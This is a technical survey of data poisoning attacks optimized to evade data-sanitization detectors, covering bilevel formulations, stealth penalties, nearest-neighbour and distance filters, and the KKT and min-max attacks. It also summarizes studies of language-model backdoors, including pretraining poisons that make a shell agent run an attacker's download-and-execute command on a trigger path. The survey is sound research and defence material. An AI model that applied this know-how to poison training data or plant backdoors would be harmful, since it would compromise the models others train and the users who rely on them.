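# Data poisoning attacks optimized to evade detectors: generators, discriminators and detection penalties

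## Data poisoning, detectors and the trade-off an attacker faces

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model makes more errors, makes errors in chosen cases, or carries a hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger later. Each such example is called a *poison*. The usual defence is *data sanitization*, in which whoever trains the model removes suspicious examples and trains on the rest. An attacker who expects this has to balance the harm the poisons do against their chance of getting past the filter, since more harmful poisons are generally more likely to be caught.

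Poisoning is possible because few organizations produce all of their own training data. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) describe several ways for outsiders to poison a dataset or model. They can leave corrupted material on the web for a crawler to collect, or send it directly to a system that learns from submissions, such as a chatbot or a spam filter. They can also join a federated learning scheme, in which many users' devices train on their own data and send model updates to a central server. The spam filter SpamBayes is an early example of a vulnerable system. An attacker can send it spam containing many words from ordinary mail, and once those messages are labeled as spam and added to the training set, the filter starts to score legitimate mail as spam too.

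### What the attacker wants

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguishes three kinds of poisoning attack by their goal. An *indiscriminate* attack (also called "untargeted" or "availability") raises the model's error on ordinary inputs. A *targeted* attack makes the model misclassify particular inputs without changing its other outputs. A *backdoor* attack uses poisoned training examples that pair a pattern, the *trigger*, with an output the attacker chooses, so that after training the model produces that output for any input containing the trigger.

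The attacker's goal affects what a defender can notice after training. If the attack causes a large rise in general error, anyone who tests the model on clean data will see it. But a backdoored model can score normally on the same test, so the training data is one of the few places where a defender can catch the attack.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which the attacker supplied at most 0.1%. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs shell commands. In the most effective version of the attack, the poisons were ordinary-looking technical documents, such as a note attached to a code change, which stated that file paths containing the word "anthropic" call for a command that downloads and runs a script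 from the attacker's server. When given requests that mentioned such a path, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test prompts. That way of counting favors the attacker, and the figure was only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. But the poisoned models scored about as well as unpoisoned ones on clean tasks and almost never issued the command without the trigger, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

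### What the attacker knows and controls

A *white-box* attacker knows the training data, the model and how the victim trains it. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume it to measure the worst case. A *black-box* attacker lacks this knowledge. Cinà and colleagues found that most black-box poisoning relies on a *surrogate model*, which is trained on similar data to stand in for the victim's model. The attacker optimizes poisons against the surrogate in the hope that they will also work on the victim's model. Alternatively, the attacker can query the victim's model and adjust the poisons based on its outputs. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds a *grey-box* case between the two, such as an attacker who has the pretrained model but not the data the victim will use to fine-tune it.

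These categories describe the attacker's knowledge of the model. Studies of stealthy poisoning also differ sharply in how much they assume the attacker knows about the detector. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) optimizes poisons against constraints taken from the defender's filters. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker knows the data and the model but not the defence. Evading a *held-out detector*, one the attacker did not use when optimizing the poisons, is much better evidence of stealth than evading a filter that was part of the attack's objective, because an optimizer will exploit the peculiarities of any one filter.

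Attackers also differ in which parts of a training example they can change. Some can change only the label. Others can change only the input, in what is called a *clean-label* attack. For example, a slightly altered picture of a dog still has the label "dog", so a person checking labels finds nothing wrong. Attackers with the most control can write whole examples, including both the input and the label.

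All of these attackers control only data. The victim still chooses the model, runs the training and can filter the data beforehand. If the victim outsources training or downloads a finished model, the attacker runs the training, and the victim may never see the training data and so cannot filter it. The attacker then has to make the model itself look harmless. Cinà and colleagues point out that an attack on general accuracy makes little sense here, because a customer who checks the delivered model on a validation set will reject it, whereas a backdoor can pass that check. Both poisoned data and poisoned models matter in practice. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security warning from November, lists poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) as ways to make attackers' code run on a user's machine. A claim that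 a backdoor is "stealthy" therefore means little unless we know whether the attacker controlled the training or only supplied data. An attacker who runs the training can shape the network's internal values directly, while one who only supplies data has to achieve the same result through a training run that someone else controls.

### Poisoning as a bilevel problem

Write C for the clean training data, P for the poisons and w for the model's parameters. The victim trains by minimizing a loss L on everything in the training set, and the attacker picks P so that the result of that training is as harmful as possible:

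maximize A(ŵ(P)) over all P in Φ,

where ŵ(P) is the w that minimizes L(C ∪ P, w).

Here A is the attacker's measure of damage, and Φ is the set of poisons the attacker could actually submit, given constraints such as a maximum number of poisons and a legal range for pixel values. This is a *bilevel problem* because the victim's optimization (the inner one) sits inside the attacker's (the outer one).

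The three goals differ only in A. For an indiscriminate attack, A is the model's loss on clean validation data. For a targeted attack, A is the negative of the model's loss on the chosen inputs, computed with the wrong labels the attacker wants, so A is largest when the model predicts those labels. For a backdoor attack, A is the same quantity computed on inputs that contain the trigger, and the attacker usually wants low loss on clean inputs as well.

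The attacker's problem is hard to solve because the trained parameters, ŵ(P), depend on the poisons. To learn whether moving one poison slightly would help, the attacker has to know how those parameters would change, which means retraining the model or approximating the effect of retraining. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that the problem is generally non-convex even when the victim's own training problem is convex. Gradient methods therefore find local optima, and better poisons may exist, so reported damage is best read as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. The computation needed to optimize each poison also explains the interest in *generators*, which are models trained once to output poisons without further optimization. The best-known is pGAN, from 2019.

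Nothing in this formulation discourages poisons that look absurd. If an example far outside the normal range changes the model most, the optimizer will select it, and a simple filter will remove it.

### Two ways of adding stealth

A *detector* gives each training example a suspicion score and flags those that score above a threshold. The score might be the example's distance from the average of its class. In the procedure Koh and colleagues study, the defender computes the scores from the whole training set, including the poisons, sets the threshold to discard the most suspicious 5% of each class, and trains on the rest.

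An attacker can write the detector into the problem as a *hard constraint*: maximize A(ŵ(P)) as before, but allow only those P in which every poison scores below the threshold. Any solution then passes the filter. Koh and colleagues take this approach against five filters. However, the defender fits the filter to data that already contain the poisons, so the boundary shifts whenever the attacker moves them. The attacker also needs to know the boundary or guess it well. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that attackers often do not know the defence, and that even when they do, the region it rejects can be too complicated to optimize against.

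Their alternative is a *penalty*. The attacker chooses some measure R of the risk of detection and maximizes a weighted sum:

(1 − s) × damage − s × detection risk.

The number s, between 0 and 1, is the *stealth weight*. At s = 0 the attacker ignores detection, which gives the original bilevel problem. At s = 1 only evasion counts, so clean data would serve as well as poisons. Varying s between these values shows how much damage the attacker gives up for each gain in stealth, which a single hard constraint cannot show. However, the penalty does not guarantee that any particular poison will evade detection, because a large enough gain in damage can outweigh the penalty on an example that a filter will certainly catch.

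The symbol α has opposite meanings in two of the original papers. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses* uses the objective αL − (1 − α)R, where L is the victim's validation error, so α weights damage and 1 − α weights stealth. *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues, 2019), which introduced pGAN, applies α to the evasion term and 1 − α to the damage term. An attack with α = 0.3 therefore has a stealth weight of 0.7 in the first paper and 0.3 in the second. Even after correcting for this difference, stealth weights can't be compared across studies, because their effect depends on the units of both terms. If detection risk is in the thousands and damage is in the tenths, stealth dominates even with a weight of 0.1.

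### How well a detector can do

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The *true positive rate* is the share of poisons it flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of clean examples it flags. Neither means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a true positive rate of 100%. Even when both rates are good, most of the flagged examples can still be clean. If poisons make up 1% of the data and a detector flags 91% of them along with 5% of the clean examples, only about one flagged example in six is a poison.

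Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Plotting one against the other over all thresholds gives a curve, and the area under it is the *AUC*. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poison scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean example, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Below 0.5, poisons tend to score as less suspicious than clean examples. AUC's weakness is that it averages over thresholds no one would use. A defender who can tolerate losing 5% of the clean data cares about the true positive rate at that point, where two detectors with equal AUC can differ considerably.

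There is a limit that no choice of score can beat. The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never overlap. Now "the detector flags this example" is itself an event. Its probability is the true positive rate if the example comes from the poisons and the false positive rate if it comes from the clean data. The difference between the two rates therefore cannot exceed the total variation distance:

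true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + total variation distance.

If the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and poisoned examples is 0.2, any detector that flags 5% of clean examples can flag at most 25% of the poisons. An attacker who does not know which detector will be used might therefore still want to imitate the clean distribution, because the bound applies to every detector that judges examples one at a time by a fixed rule. A detector that looks at many examples together has more information and is not subject to this bound.

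### A worked example

Suppose each training example is a single number. Clean values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, N(0,1), and poisons follow N(δ,1), the same bell curve moved to the right by δ. The attacker wants to raise the average of the pooled data, and damage is the size of the increase. The defender discards every value above 1.645, which removes 5% of the clean values.

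If poisons make up a fraction p of the total, the pooled average moves by p × δ. A shift of 0.15 requires 30% poisons at δ = 0.5, but only 5% at δ = 3. The last column of the table gives the shift that remains after filtering, relative to clean data put through the same filter.

| δ | Poisons flagged | AUC | Total variation distance | Poison fraction of total needed for a shift of 0.15 | Shift left after filtering |
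|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.64 | 0.20 | 30% | 0.105 |
| 1 | 26% | 0.76 | 0.38 | 15% | 0.081 |
| 3 | 91% | 0.98 | 0.87 | 5% | 0.006 |

Without a filter, the three attacks do equal damage, and the one with the fewest poisons takes the least effort. With the filter, the attack at δ = 3 has almost no effect, while the attack at δ = 0.5 keeps about two thirds of its effect. Each stealthier poison does less damage, so the attacker needs more of them.

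Suppose instead that the attacker has a fixed budget of 5% of the total. After filtering, the shift is 0.017 at δ = 0.5, peaks at about 0.028 near δ = 1.3, and falls to 0.006 at δ = 3. The best attack is therefore a compromise between a larger δ and getting past the filter, and a stealth weight is a way to search for it. An attacker who knows the threshold can do better by treating it as a hard constraint. Placing all the poisons at 1.64, just under the cut, loses none of them and achieves a shift of about 0.09 with the same 5%. However, it also creates a conspicuous spike of identical values, which this filter ignores but a different, held-out detector might not.

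Whether attackers can poison a larger number of data points depends on where the data come from. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that they often can. A factory's sensors tend to come from a few suppliers, so an attacker can use one vulnerability to compromise many devices with little extra effort, and it makes sense to alter many readings slightly. Poisoning 30% of the data is less plausible for text gathered from the whole web.

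The arithmetic in the example also fits backdoors poorly, because it treats damage as an average over all the data. A backdoor concerns inputs that clean data rarely contain, so the poisons have little to outweigh. In October 2025 Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of all training tokens. The number needed stayed roughly constant while the clean data grew more than twentyfold, so the success of this simple backdoor depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

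### Suspicious examples and suspicious datasets

Besides looking for individual poisons, a defender can test whether the dataset as a whole has changed. The change may be obvious even when no individual example looks odd. Suppose the defender has 1,000 values from the example above and knows that clean values average 0. The average of 1,000 clean values typically strays from 0 by about 0.03. A shift of 0.15 is almost five times that, so a test that raises a false alarm on 5% of clean datasets would catch any of the three attacks in the table more than 99% of the time. That includes the attack at δ = 0.5, where the filter misses 87% of the poisons.

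Such an alarm does not identify the poisons, so the safe response may be to discard the whole dataset. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues treat this as the attacker's main reason for stealth, because the attack achieves nothing if the training set is discarded. This kind of comparison also needs a *trusted set* (examples the defender knows to be clean) or some other record of normal data, and legitimate data also drift over time.

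Attackers can also coordinate poisons to evade detection. Koh and colleagues observe that a filter that flags isolated examples will pass a tight cluster of poisons, because each has the others as neighbours and the cluster is strange only as a group. Using many mild poisons or packing a few into a cluster makes each example look acceptable, but both can leave a trace in the dataset as a whole. A few hundred documents among billions barely change any overall average, so a defender looking for a small backdoor this way has to know which feature of the data to examine.

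## Optimized poisons without an evasion term, 2012 to 2018

Most early work on optimized poisoning used a stealth weight of 0. Researchers wanted to know how much damage a few training examples could do, and they usually required only that the poisons have legal feature values, such as pixels between black and white. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) was one exception. It optimized fake data for recommender systems to serve the attacker's goals while imitating normal users. But the best-known attacks of the period were not designed to avoid detection, and in 2018 researchers found that simple filters undid much of their effect.

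### Moving one poison against a support vector machine

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin. Their attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm, and adds a single poison, which starts as a copy of a real example from one class with the other class's label. The attacker keeps that label and changes the features in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the trained classifier's loss on separate validation data.

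Biggio and colleagues found that direction without retraining for every possible change to the poison. A fully trained support vector machine satisfies a known set of equations, and for a small enough change the same training examples still define the margin. They could therefore differentiate the equations and solve for the change in the boundary. After each step, the attack updates the classifier's exact solution and computes a new gradient, stopping when the validation loss no longer rises appreciably.

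They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 greyscale images, with 100 training images at a time. In their example runs, one poison raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than mislabelling one image did. One poison was about 1% of the training data, and such small training sets make the attack look stronger than it would be in practice. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, later kept the number of poisons at 3% of the clean data and found that this attack did less damage as the training set grew.

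The 2012 experiments hinted at the detection problem. With a linear classifier, the validation loss kept rising as the poison moved away from the data, so Biggio and colleagues had to stop the search once it had moved too far. In a two-dimensional demonstration, the poison stopped only at the corner of the box they had drawn around the data. They needed this limit to make the search end, and did not test whether a filter would catch the resulting poison.

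*Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and Brown, 2018; first presented in 2015) applied the same approach to LASSO, a linear method that discards less useful features by setting their weights to zero. In a malware detection task, inserting less than 5% poisoned samples made LASSO's choice of features almost random.

### Back-gradient optimization

For a model with parameters w, these attacks compute how the damage A changes as a poison x moves:

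gradient of A with respect to x = −(∇ₓ∇_w L)(∇²_w L)⁻¹ ∇_w A,

where L is the victim's training loss. Reading from the right, ∇_w A gives the effect of each parameter on the damage. The middle factor is the inverse of the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it determines how far the trained parameters shift in response to a small push. The left factor describes how moving the poison changes that push.

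With p parameters, the Hessian has p² entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to p³. A network of 450,000 parameters, which is small by current standards, has a Hessian with about 200 billion entries. Iterative methods can avoid building the matrix, but the formula still assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss almost exactly, and people usually stop training neural networks well before that.

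Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, removed the need for an exact solution. They replaced the fully trained model with the model after T steps of gradient descent, each of which has the form

w_{t+1} = w_t − η ∇_w L(w_t),

where η is the step size. The poison affects the loss, and so affects every step. The attacker starts from the final parameters and works backwards, adding up the poison's influence on each step. Done in the obvious way, this requires keeping all T versions of the parameters in memory. The back-gradient method instead reconstructs them by running the training in reverse, adding back at each step what gradient descent had subtracted. The cost grows in proportion to T, and 60 to 200 steps were enough in their main experiments.

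They tested the attack on spam and ransomware detection, with 100 clean training examples for each. On the spam data, poisons making up 15% of the training data raised the test error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% and of a small neural network to 25%. Poisons optimized against one linear classifier worked about as well on the other and somewhat less well on the neural network. Poisons optimized against the neural network did much less damage to the linear classifiers.

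A larger network was harder to poison in one test. Muñoz-González and colleagues added 10 poisons to 1,000 images of three digits and attacked a convolutional network. Its error hardly changed, while the same number of poisons raised a linear classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%. The poisons aimed at the convolutional network were visually indistinguishable from the images they started as.

### The cost of optimizing poisons one at a time

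Both methods adjust one poison at a time and have to update or partly retrain the model after each adjustment. The total computation is roughly the number of poisons, times the adjustments per poison, times the computation for a training run. All three tend to grow with the size of the network and its training set.

Lu and colleagues measured this by running the back-gradient attack on the full MNIST dataset, again with poisons equal to 3% of the clean data. The attack took 27 hours against a linear classifier, 239 hours against a three-layer network and 2,153 hours (about 90 days) against a convolutional network. Test accuracy fell by 2.53, 0.37 and 0.09 percentage points respectively. They did not attempt the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, because it would have required too much computation.

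Bilevel attacks can be slow even against linear models. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) found that an existing one needed almost five hours to produce 75 poisons against a linear classifier trained on only 300 CIFAR-10 images. Their own simple rule, which never retrains the victim's model, took about seven seconds and did comparable damage.

### The first generator

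Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, tried to reduce the computation by having a second network produce the poisons. Their attacker knows the victim's architecture and exact weights. Their baseline was what they call the direct gradient method. The victim's network takes one training step on a poison, and the attacker measures its loss on a group of clean images. The attacker then alters one pixel value slightly, measures the loss again, and repeats this for every pixel value before updating the poison. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so each update takes a lot of computation.

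Their alternative uses an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The attack runs in a loop:

1. The attacker feeds a real image into the autoencoder, and gives the output a wrong label. This is the poison.
2. The victim's network takes a training step on the poison.
3. The attacker runs clean images through the altered network, recording the loss and its gradient with respect to those images.
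4. The attacker updates the autoencoder with a weighted version of this gradient. The weight depends on whether the loss has risen since the previous round, so that updates which increase the damage earn a reward and others a penalty.
5. The autoencoder outputs a new poison, and the loop repeats until the loss stops rising appreciably.

This avoids the pixel-by-pixel measurements, as well as the second derivatives that an exact gradient would require. But the attacker gets a less direct signal, because the gradient in step 3 measures how the loss depends on the clean images rather than on the poison.

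Before the attack, accuracy was 96.82% for the MNIST network and 71.20% for the CIFAR-10 network. The table shows the time needed per poison and the lowest accuracy each attack reached. "Group" is the number of clean images used to measure the loss.

| Dataset and group | Time, direct gradient | Time, generator | Speed-up | Accuracy, direct gradient | Accuracy, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
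| MNIST, 1,000 | 346 s | 3.9 s | 89× | 8.8% | 16.6% |
| MNIST, 10 | 4.2 s | 3.8 s | 1.1× | 9.7% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 3,448 s | 14.4 s | 239× | 20.5% | 20.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 260 s | 12.6 s | 21× | 20.8% | 23.4% |

The generator did about 7 to 8 points less damage than the baseline on MNIST and between 0 and 3 points less on CIFAR-10. It was up to 239 times faster, but that baseline is especially slow. The back-gradient method, published a few months later, obtains the gradient for every pixel in a single backward pass, and Yang and colleagues' figures do not show that a generator would have a similar speed advantage over it. The generator makes each round faster but, as Cinà and colleagues point out, still retrains the target model at every iteration.

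The accuracy figures also call for caution. In one MNIST run, a single unoptimized, mislabeled image cut the network's accuracy to about 70%, so individual examples had far more influence here than in an ordinary training run. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that regularly retraining a larger network could weaken the attack.

### A check on the victim's loss

Yang and colleagues also proposed a defence in which the model's trainer records the loss on each incoming example and counts a warning whenever it exceeds a threshold. After enough warnings, the trainer tests the model on validation data. If the accuracy is abnormal, the trainer raises an alarm, and otherwise resets the count. This adds little computation because training already calculates the loss.

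On MNIST, the smallest loss from a poisoned input was clearly larger than the largest loss from a normal one. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a single plot of randomly selected inputs with artificial labels, without true or false positive rates. An accidental labeling mistake could also produce a high loss. The generator's objective did not reward keeping the loss on its poisons low, so the test does not show how well the check would work against an attacker who tried to evade it.

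Yang and colleagues' method does not control how detectable the poisons are. They call the victim's network the "discriminator", but it only measures damage, and no part of the system learns to tell poisons from clean data. The autoencoder's first outputs may well resemble ordinary images, but the objective does not penalize it for drifting away from them. Muñoz-González and colleagues make the same criticism in their 2019 pGAN paper.

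### A distance filter for each class

In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) tested whether a filter could find optimized poisons. Their defender splits a trusted set by class and builds a detector for each class that scores an example by its distance from trusted examples with the same label. One version uses the distance to the fifth-nearest trusted example, and another, which needs less computation, uses the distance to the nearest of 20 chosen at random. The defender sets the threshold at, for example, the 99th percentile of the trusted examples' scores, which should discard about 1% of clean data. Before training, the defender removes any new example that scores above the threshold for its labeled class.

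Separate detectors for each class matter because many poisons are mislabeled. An image of a 1 labeled "7" may look normal among all the digits but odd among the 7s.

Paudice and colleagues adapted their attack from Xiao and colleagues' LASSO method, retraining the classifier every time they computed a poison's gradient. They tested it on Spambase, a collection of emails, with 200 clean training examples, and on MNIST images of 1s and 7s, with 800. The table gives average test error when the number of poisons equals 20% of the clean data (one sixth of the total). These results are for the detector that needs less computation, with a 99th-percentile threshold.

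| Attack and dataset | Error without poisons | Error with poisons, no filter | Error with poisons, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized, Spambase | 11.2% | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| Random label flips, Spambase | 11.2% | 18.0% | 14.9% |
| Optimized, MNIST | 3.7% | 39.1% | 7.0% |

On both datasets, the filter eliminated more than 90% of the extra error caused by the optimized attack. Paudice and colleagues report test errors rather than the share of poisons removed, but one result on Spambase suggests that the filter caught nearly all of them. With the fifth-nearest-neighbour detector, the error was 11.4% at every poisoning level from 0% to 20%, with the same spread between runs, as if the classifier had trained on the same data each time. On MNIST, the attack still caused some extra error after filtering.

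Filtering also reversed the ranking of the attacks. On unfiltered Spambase data, the optimized attack did slightly more damage than random label flipping, in which the attacker gives ordinary examples the wrong label, but after filtering, random flipping did far more. The flipped examples have realistic features and lie closer, on average, to the class whose label they carry, so the detector misses more of them.

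These tests favored the defender in two ways. The trusted set was as large as the clean training set, although the proposal calls for only a small fraction of trusted data, and Paudice and colleagues tested only linear classifiers. Muñoz-González and colleagues nevertheless reused the nearest-neighbour detector a year later to test pGAN's poisons against deep networks.

### Why the optimizer leaves the clean data

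An attacker with few poisons needs each one to have a large effect. In a linear classifier trained with squared error, as in Paudice and colleagues' experiments, an example x with label y pulls on the weights w in proportion to

(w·x + b − y) x,

where b is a constant the classifier also learns. The first factor is the prediction error on that example. If a poison moves away from the boundary on the wrong side for its label, both the error and x itself grow, so doubling a large distance roughly quadruples the pull. Clean examples near the boundary have small errors and offer little resistance.

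Paudice and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping clouds of 25 points each and one poison point. The validation error rises as the poison moves outward, so the optimizer pushes it to the edge of the permitted box, far from the other points with its label. Without the box, the poison could keep moving outward indefinitely. Limits on individual features do not prevent this for images either, because 784 legal pixel values can still form an image very unlike a digit.

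In *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) independently reached the same conclusion in the same month. Attacks on feature selection that maximized only damage were highly effective, but a very simple outlier detector could easily find the poisons. They therefore added a penalty for outlying poisons to the attacker's objective.

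## Detectors as constraints on the attack, 2018

Frederickson and colleagues' penalty discourages outlying poisons but does not forbid them. In November 2018, Koh and colleagues imposed a stricter limit, allowing their optimizer to choose only poisons that certain filters would let through. Common filters had defeated every existing attack the team tried, but the team's own attacks, using poisons equal to 3% of the clean data, raised a linear spam classifier's test error from 3% to 24% despite the defender's filtering.

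### Five filters and the examples they pass

The attacker sees the clean training data and the test data before choosing the poisons. The defender discards the most suspicious 5% of each class and trains a linear classifier on the rest. In the table, μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the two classes and μ_y is the average for label y. The defender computes these averages with the poisons included.

| Filter | Suspicion score of an example x labeled y | Examples that pass |
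|---|---|---|
| L2 | Distance from x to μ_y | A ball around each class average |
| Slab | Absolute value of (μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y) | A band between two parallel planes |
| Loss | Loss on the example, under a model trained on the unfiltered data | Everything on the right side of that model's boundary, or not too far on the wrong side |
| SVD | Distance from x to the subspace that captures most of the data's variation | Everything near that subspace, however far along it |
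| k-NN | Distance from x to its fifth-nearest neighbour | Any place with enough other examples close by |

The L2 filter treats all directions alike. In text data with thousands of word counts, most of an example's distance from its class average comes from words unrelated to the class, which can hide a change that matters. The slab filter therefore measures distance only along the line joining the two class averages. For a linear model, the loss filter works similarly but learns the relevant direction from the data. The SVD (singular-value decomposition) filter assumes that clean data lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. Koh and colleagues chose the smallest subspace that left less than 5% of the data's total squared size unexplained.

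Some of these filters change much more than others when a few poisons are added. The L2 and slab filters depend on class averages, which a few poisons can move only slightly. If the two classes are equally large and the attacker gives every poison the same label, poisons equal to 3% of the clean data equal 6% of that class's clean data. If each poison must stay within the L2 filter's radius, they can move the class average by at most 6% of that radius. An attacker can therefore treat these two filters as nearly fixed and search inside the region they allow.

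The k-NN filter is much easier to influence, since six poisons in one spot are enough to give one another the lowest possible score, wherever the spot is. Clustering also helps against the other two filters. A large enough cluster can pull the SVD filter's subspace toward itself. It also makes the model behind the loss filter more likely to fit the poisons, because fitting one of them means fitting them all.

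### Why two distinct poisons are enough

Koh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, clustering the poisons does not make them less harmful. The proof applies when the victim trains a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression model, the filter is fixed, and the examples it passes form a convex set for each class, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. Under these conditions, an attacker who can produce a model with some set of poisons can also produce it with copies of just two points, one per class.

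The reason is easiest to see for a support vector machine that minimizes its summed loss plus a regularization term, which penalizes large weights. The loss on an example is

max(0, 1 − y w·x),

where y is +1 or −1. An example with y w·x below 1 pulls the weights w in the direction yx. An example with y w·x above 1 exerts no pull, because the model already fits it with room to spare. Training ends at the w where all the pulls and the regularization balance.

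The attacker can replace each poison labeled +1 that pulls at w with the average of all such poisons. The total pull is unchanged, since m copies of the average add up to the same vector as the m originals. The average passes the filter because the permitted set is convex. It also pulls at full strength, because if w·x is below 1 for each of the originals, it is below 1 for their average. The attacker does the same for the poisons labeled −1 and drops any poisons that exerted no pull. The forces still balance at w, and since the training problem is convex, w is still the solution.

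In logistic regression, every example pulls on the model, but the pull is weaker the better the model fits the example. The attacker therefore needs to replace the poisoned examples with copies of their weighted average, where each example's weight is the strength of its pull. The shape of the logistic loss ensures that this takes no more copies than there were poisoned examples. The number of copies may not be a whole number, but this matters little when there are many.

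The conditions exclude some of the cases that Koh and colleagues tested. The regions that the k-NN filter accepts are generally not convex, though a cluster still gets past the filter. Word counts must be whole numbers, but the average of several emails usually contains fractions of words. Koh and colleagues therefore optimized as if fractions were allowed and then rounded at random, so that a count of 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise.

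The filter also has to stay fixed. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied an attacker who can shift the filter, and found that the best attack on a two-class support vector machine may then need four points, two in each class. In each class, one point influences the model directly, while the other has no direct influence but counts toward the class average and so can help shift the filter.

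### Three ways around the bilevel problem

The filters constrain the attacker's bilevel problem by requiring every poisoned example to lie inside F, the set of examples that the filters pass. Koh and colleagues developed three attacks that approximate this problem in different ways.

The *influence attack* most resembles the earlier gradient methods. It uses the inverse-Hessian formula given above to move each poison in the direction that most increases the test loss. If a step takes the poison outside F, the attack moves it back in. With two distinct points, the attack has only two positions to optimize, however many copies the attacker submits. But it still has to recompute the victim's model after every step, and it can get stuck in a local optimum.

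The *KKT attack* avoids this by choosing the damaged model first. The attacker looks for *decoy parameters*, which give high test error but low loss on the training data. Koh and colleagues obtained candidates by training on the clean data together with repeated, wrongly labeled copies of test examples. The attacker then looks for poisons that lead the victim to those parameters. The attack is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at the solution of a constrained optimization problem.

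For a support vector machine, the condition is simple. Call the decoy parameters w\*, and let g be the average gradient of the loss on the clean data at w\*. Let ε be the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples, made up of ε₊ copies of a point x₊ labeled +1 and ε₋ copies of a point x₋ labeled −1, counted the same way. With regularization strength λ, training ends at w\* if

ε₊x₊ − ε₋x₋ = g + (1 + ε)λw\*,

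provided that both points are still pulling. The attacker knows everything on the right-hand side. Once the split between ε₊ and ε₋ is fixed, finding the two permitted points that come closest to satisfying the equation is a convex problem, which standard software solves quickly. The attacker tries several splits and several decoys, and keeps the combination that does the most damage. Some decoys will be out of reach, because no permitted poisons pull hard enough.

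This made the KKT attack over 600 times as fast as the influence attack on the Enron spam data. The KKT attack reached a test error of 17% in 27 seconds, while the influence attack took 286 minutes. The influence attack was too slow for large datasets. pGAN, published the following year, reduced the computation needed by using a generator instead.

The *min-max attack* adapts the method that Steinhardt and colleagues introduced in 2017. It replaces the test loss with a quantity that is easier to maximize and that also gives the defender an approximate limit on the damage any attack can do.

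### The min-max bound

Let n be the number of clean examples, so the attacker adds εn poisons. Steinhardt and colleagues derive the bound from the test loss in the following steps.

1. Replace the test loss with the average loss on the clean training data. The two are close if the dataset is large and the model is regularized enough not to overfit.
2. Add the loss on the poisons that pass the filter. Losses are never negative, so the total can only go up.
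3. Assume that the victim trains on all the clean data, including the few clean examples that the filter would have removed. This changes little unless the filter is aggressive.
4. The victim chooses w to minimize exactly this total, so the worst case is the maximum over P of the minimum over w.
5. Swap the order, letting the attacker choose after seeing w. This can only help the attacker, so the result is at least as large.

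After the swap, the attacker faces a fixed w and does best by putting every poison at the single permitted point with the highest loss. The bound is therefore

test loss ≲ min over w of [average clean loss + ε × highest loss of any example in F].

The symbol ≲ reflects the approximations in steps 1 and 3. If some w fits the clean data well and has no large loss anywhere in F, no attack can do much damage. At ε = 0.03, the second term reaches 0.3 only if some permitted example has a loss of 10, which is ten times the loss of an example on the decision boundary. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so a limit on the average loss also limits the error rate.

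The algorithm that computes the bound also constructs an attack. It starts with an untrained model, finds the permitted example with the highest loss, and adds it to the poisons. It then updates the model using the clean data and the new poison, and repeats until it has εn poisons. Each intermediate model gives a valid bound, and the algorithm keeps the lowest. If the filter is fixed and the loss is convex, the gap between this bound and the training loss that the attack causes shrinks toward zero as the number of poisons grows.

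On the pictures of handwritten 1s and 7s, most of the poisoned examples clustered tightly around one point at the edge of the permitted region, although nothing in the algorithm required this.

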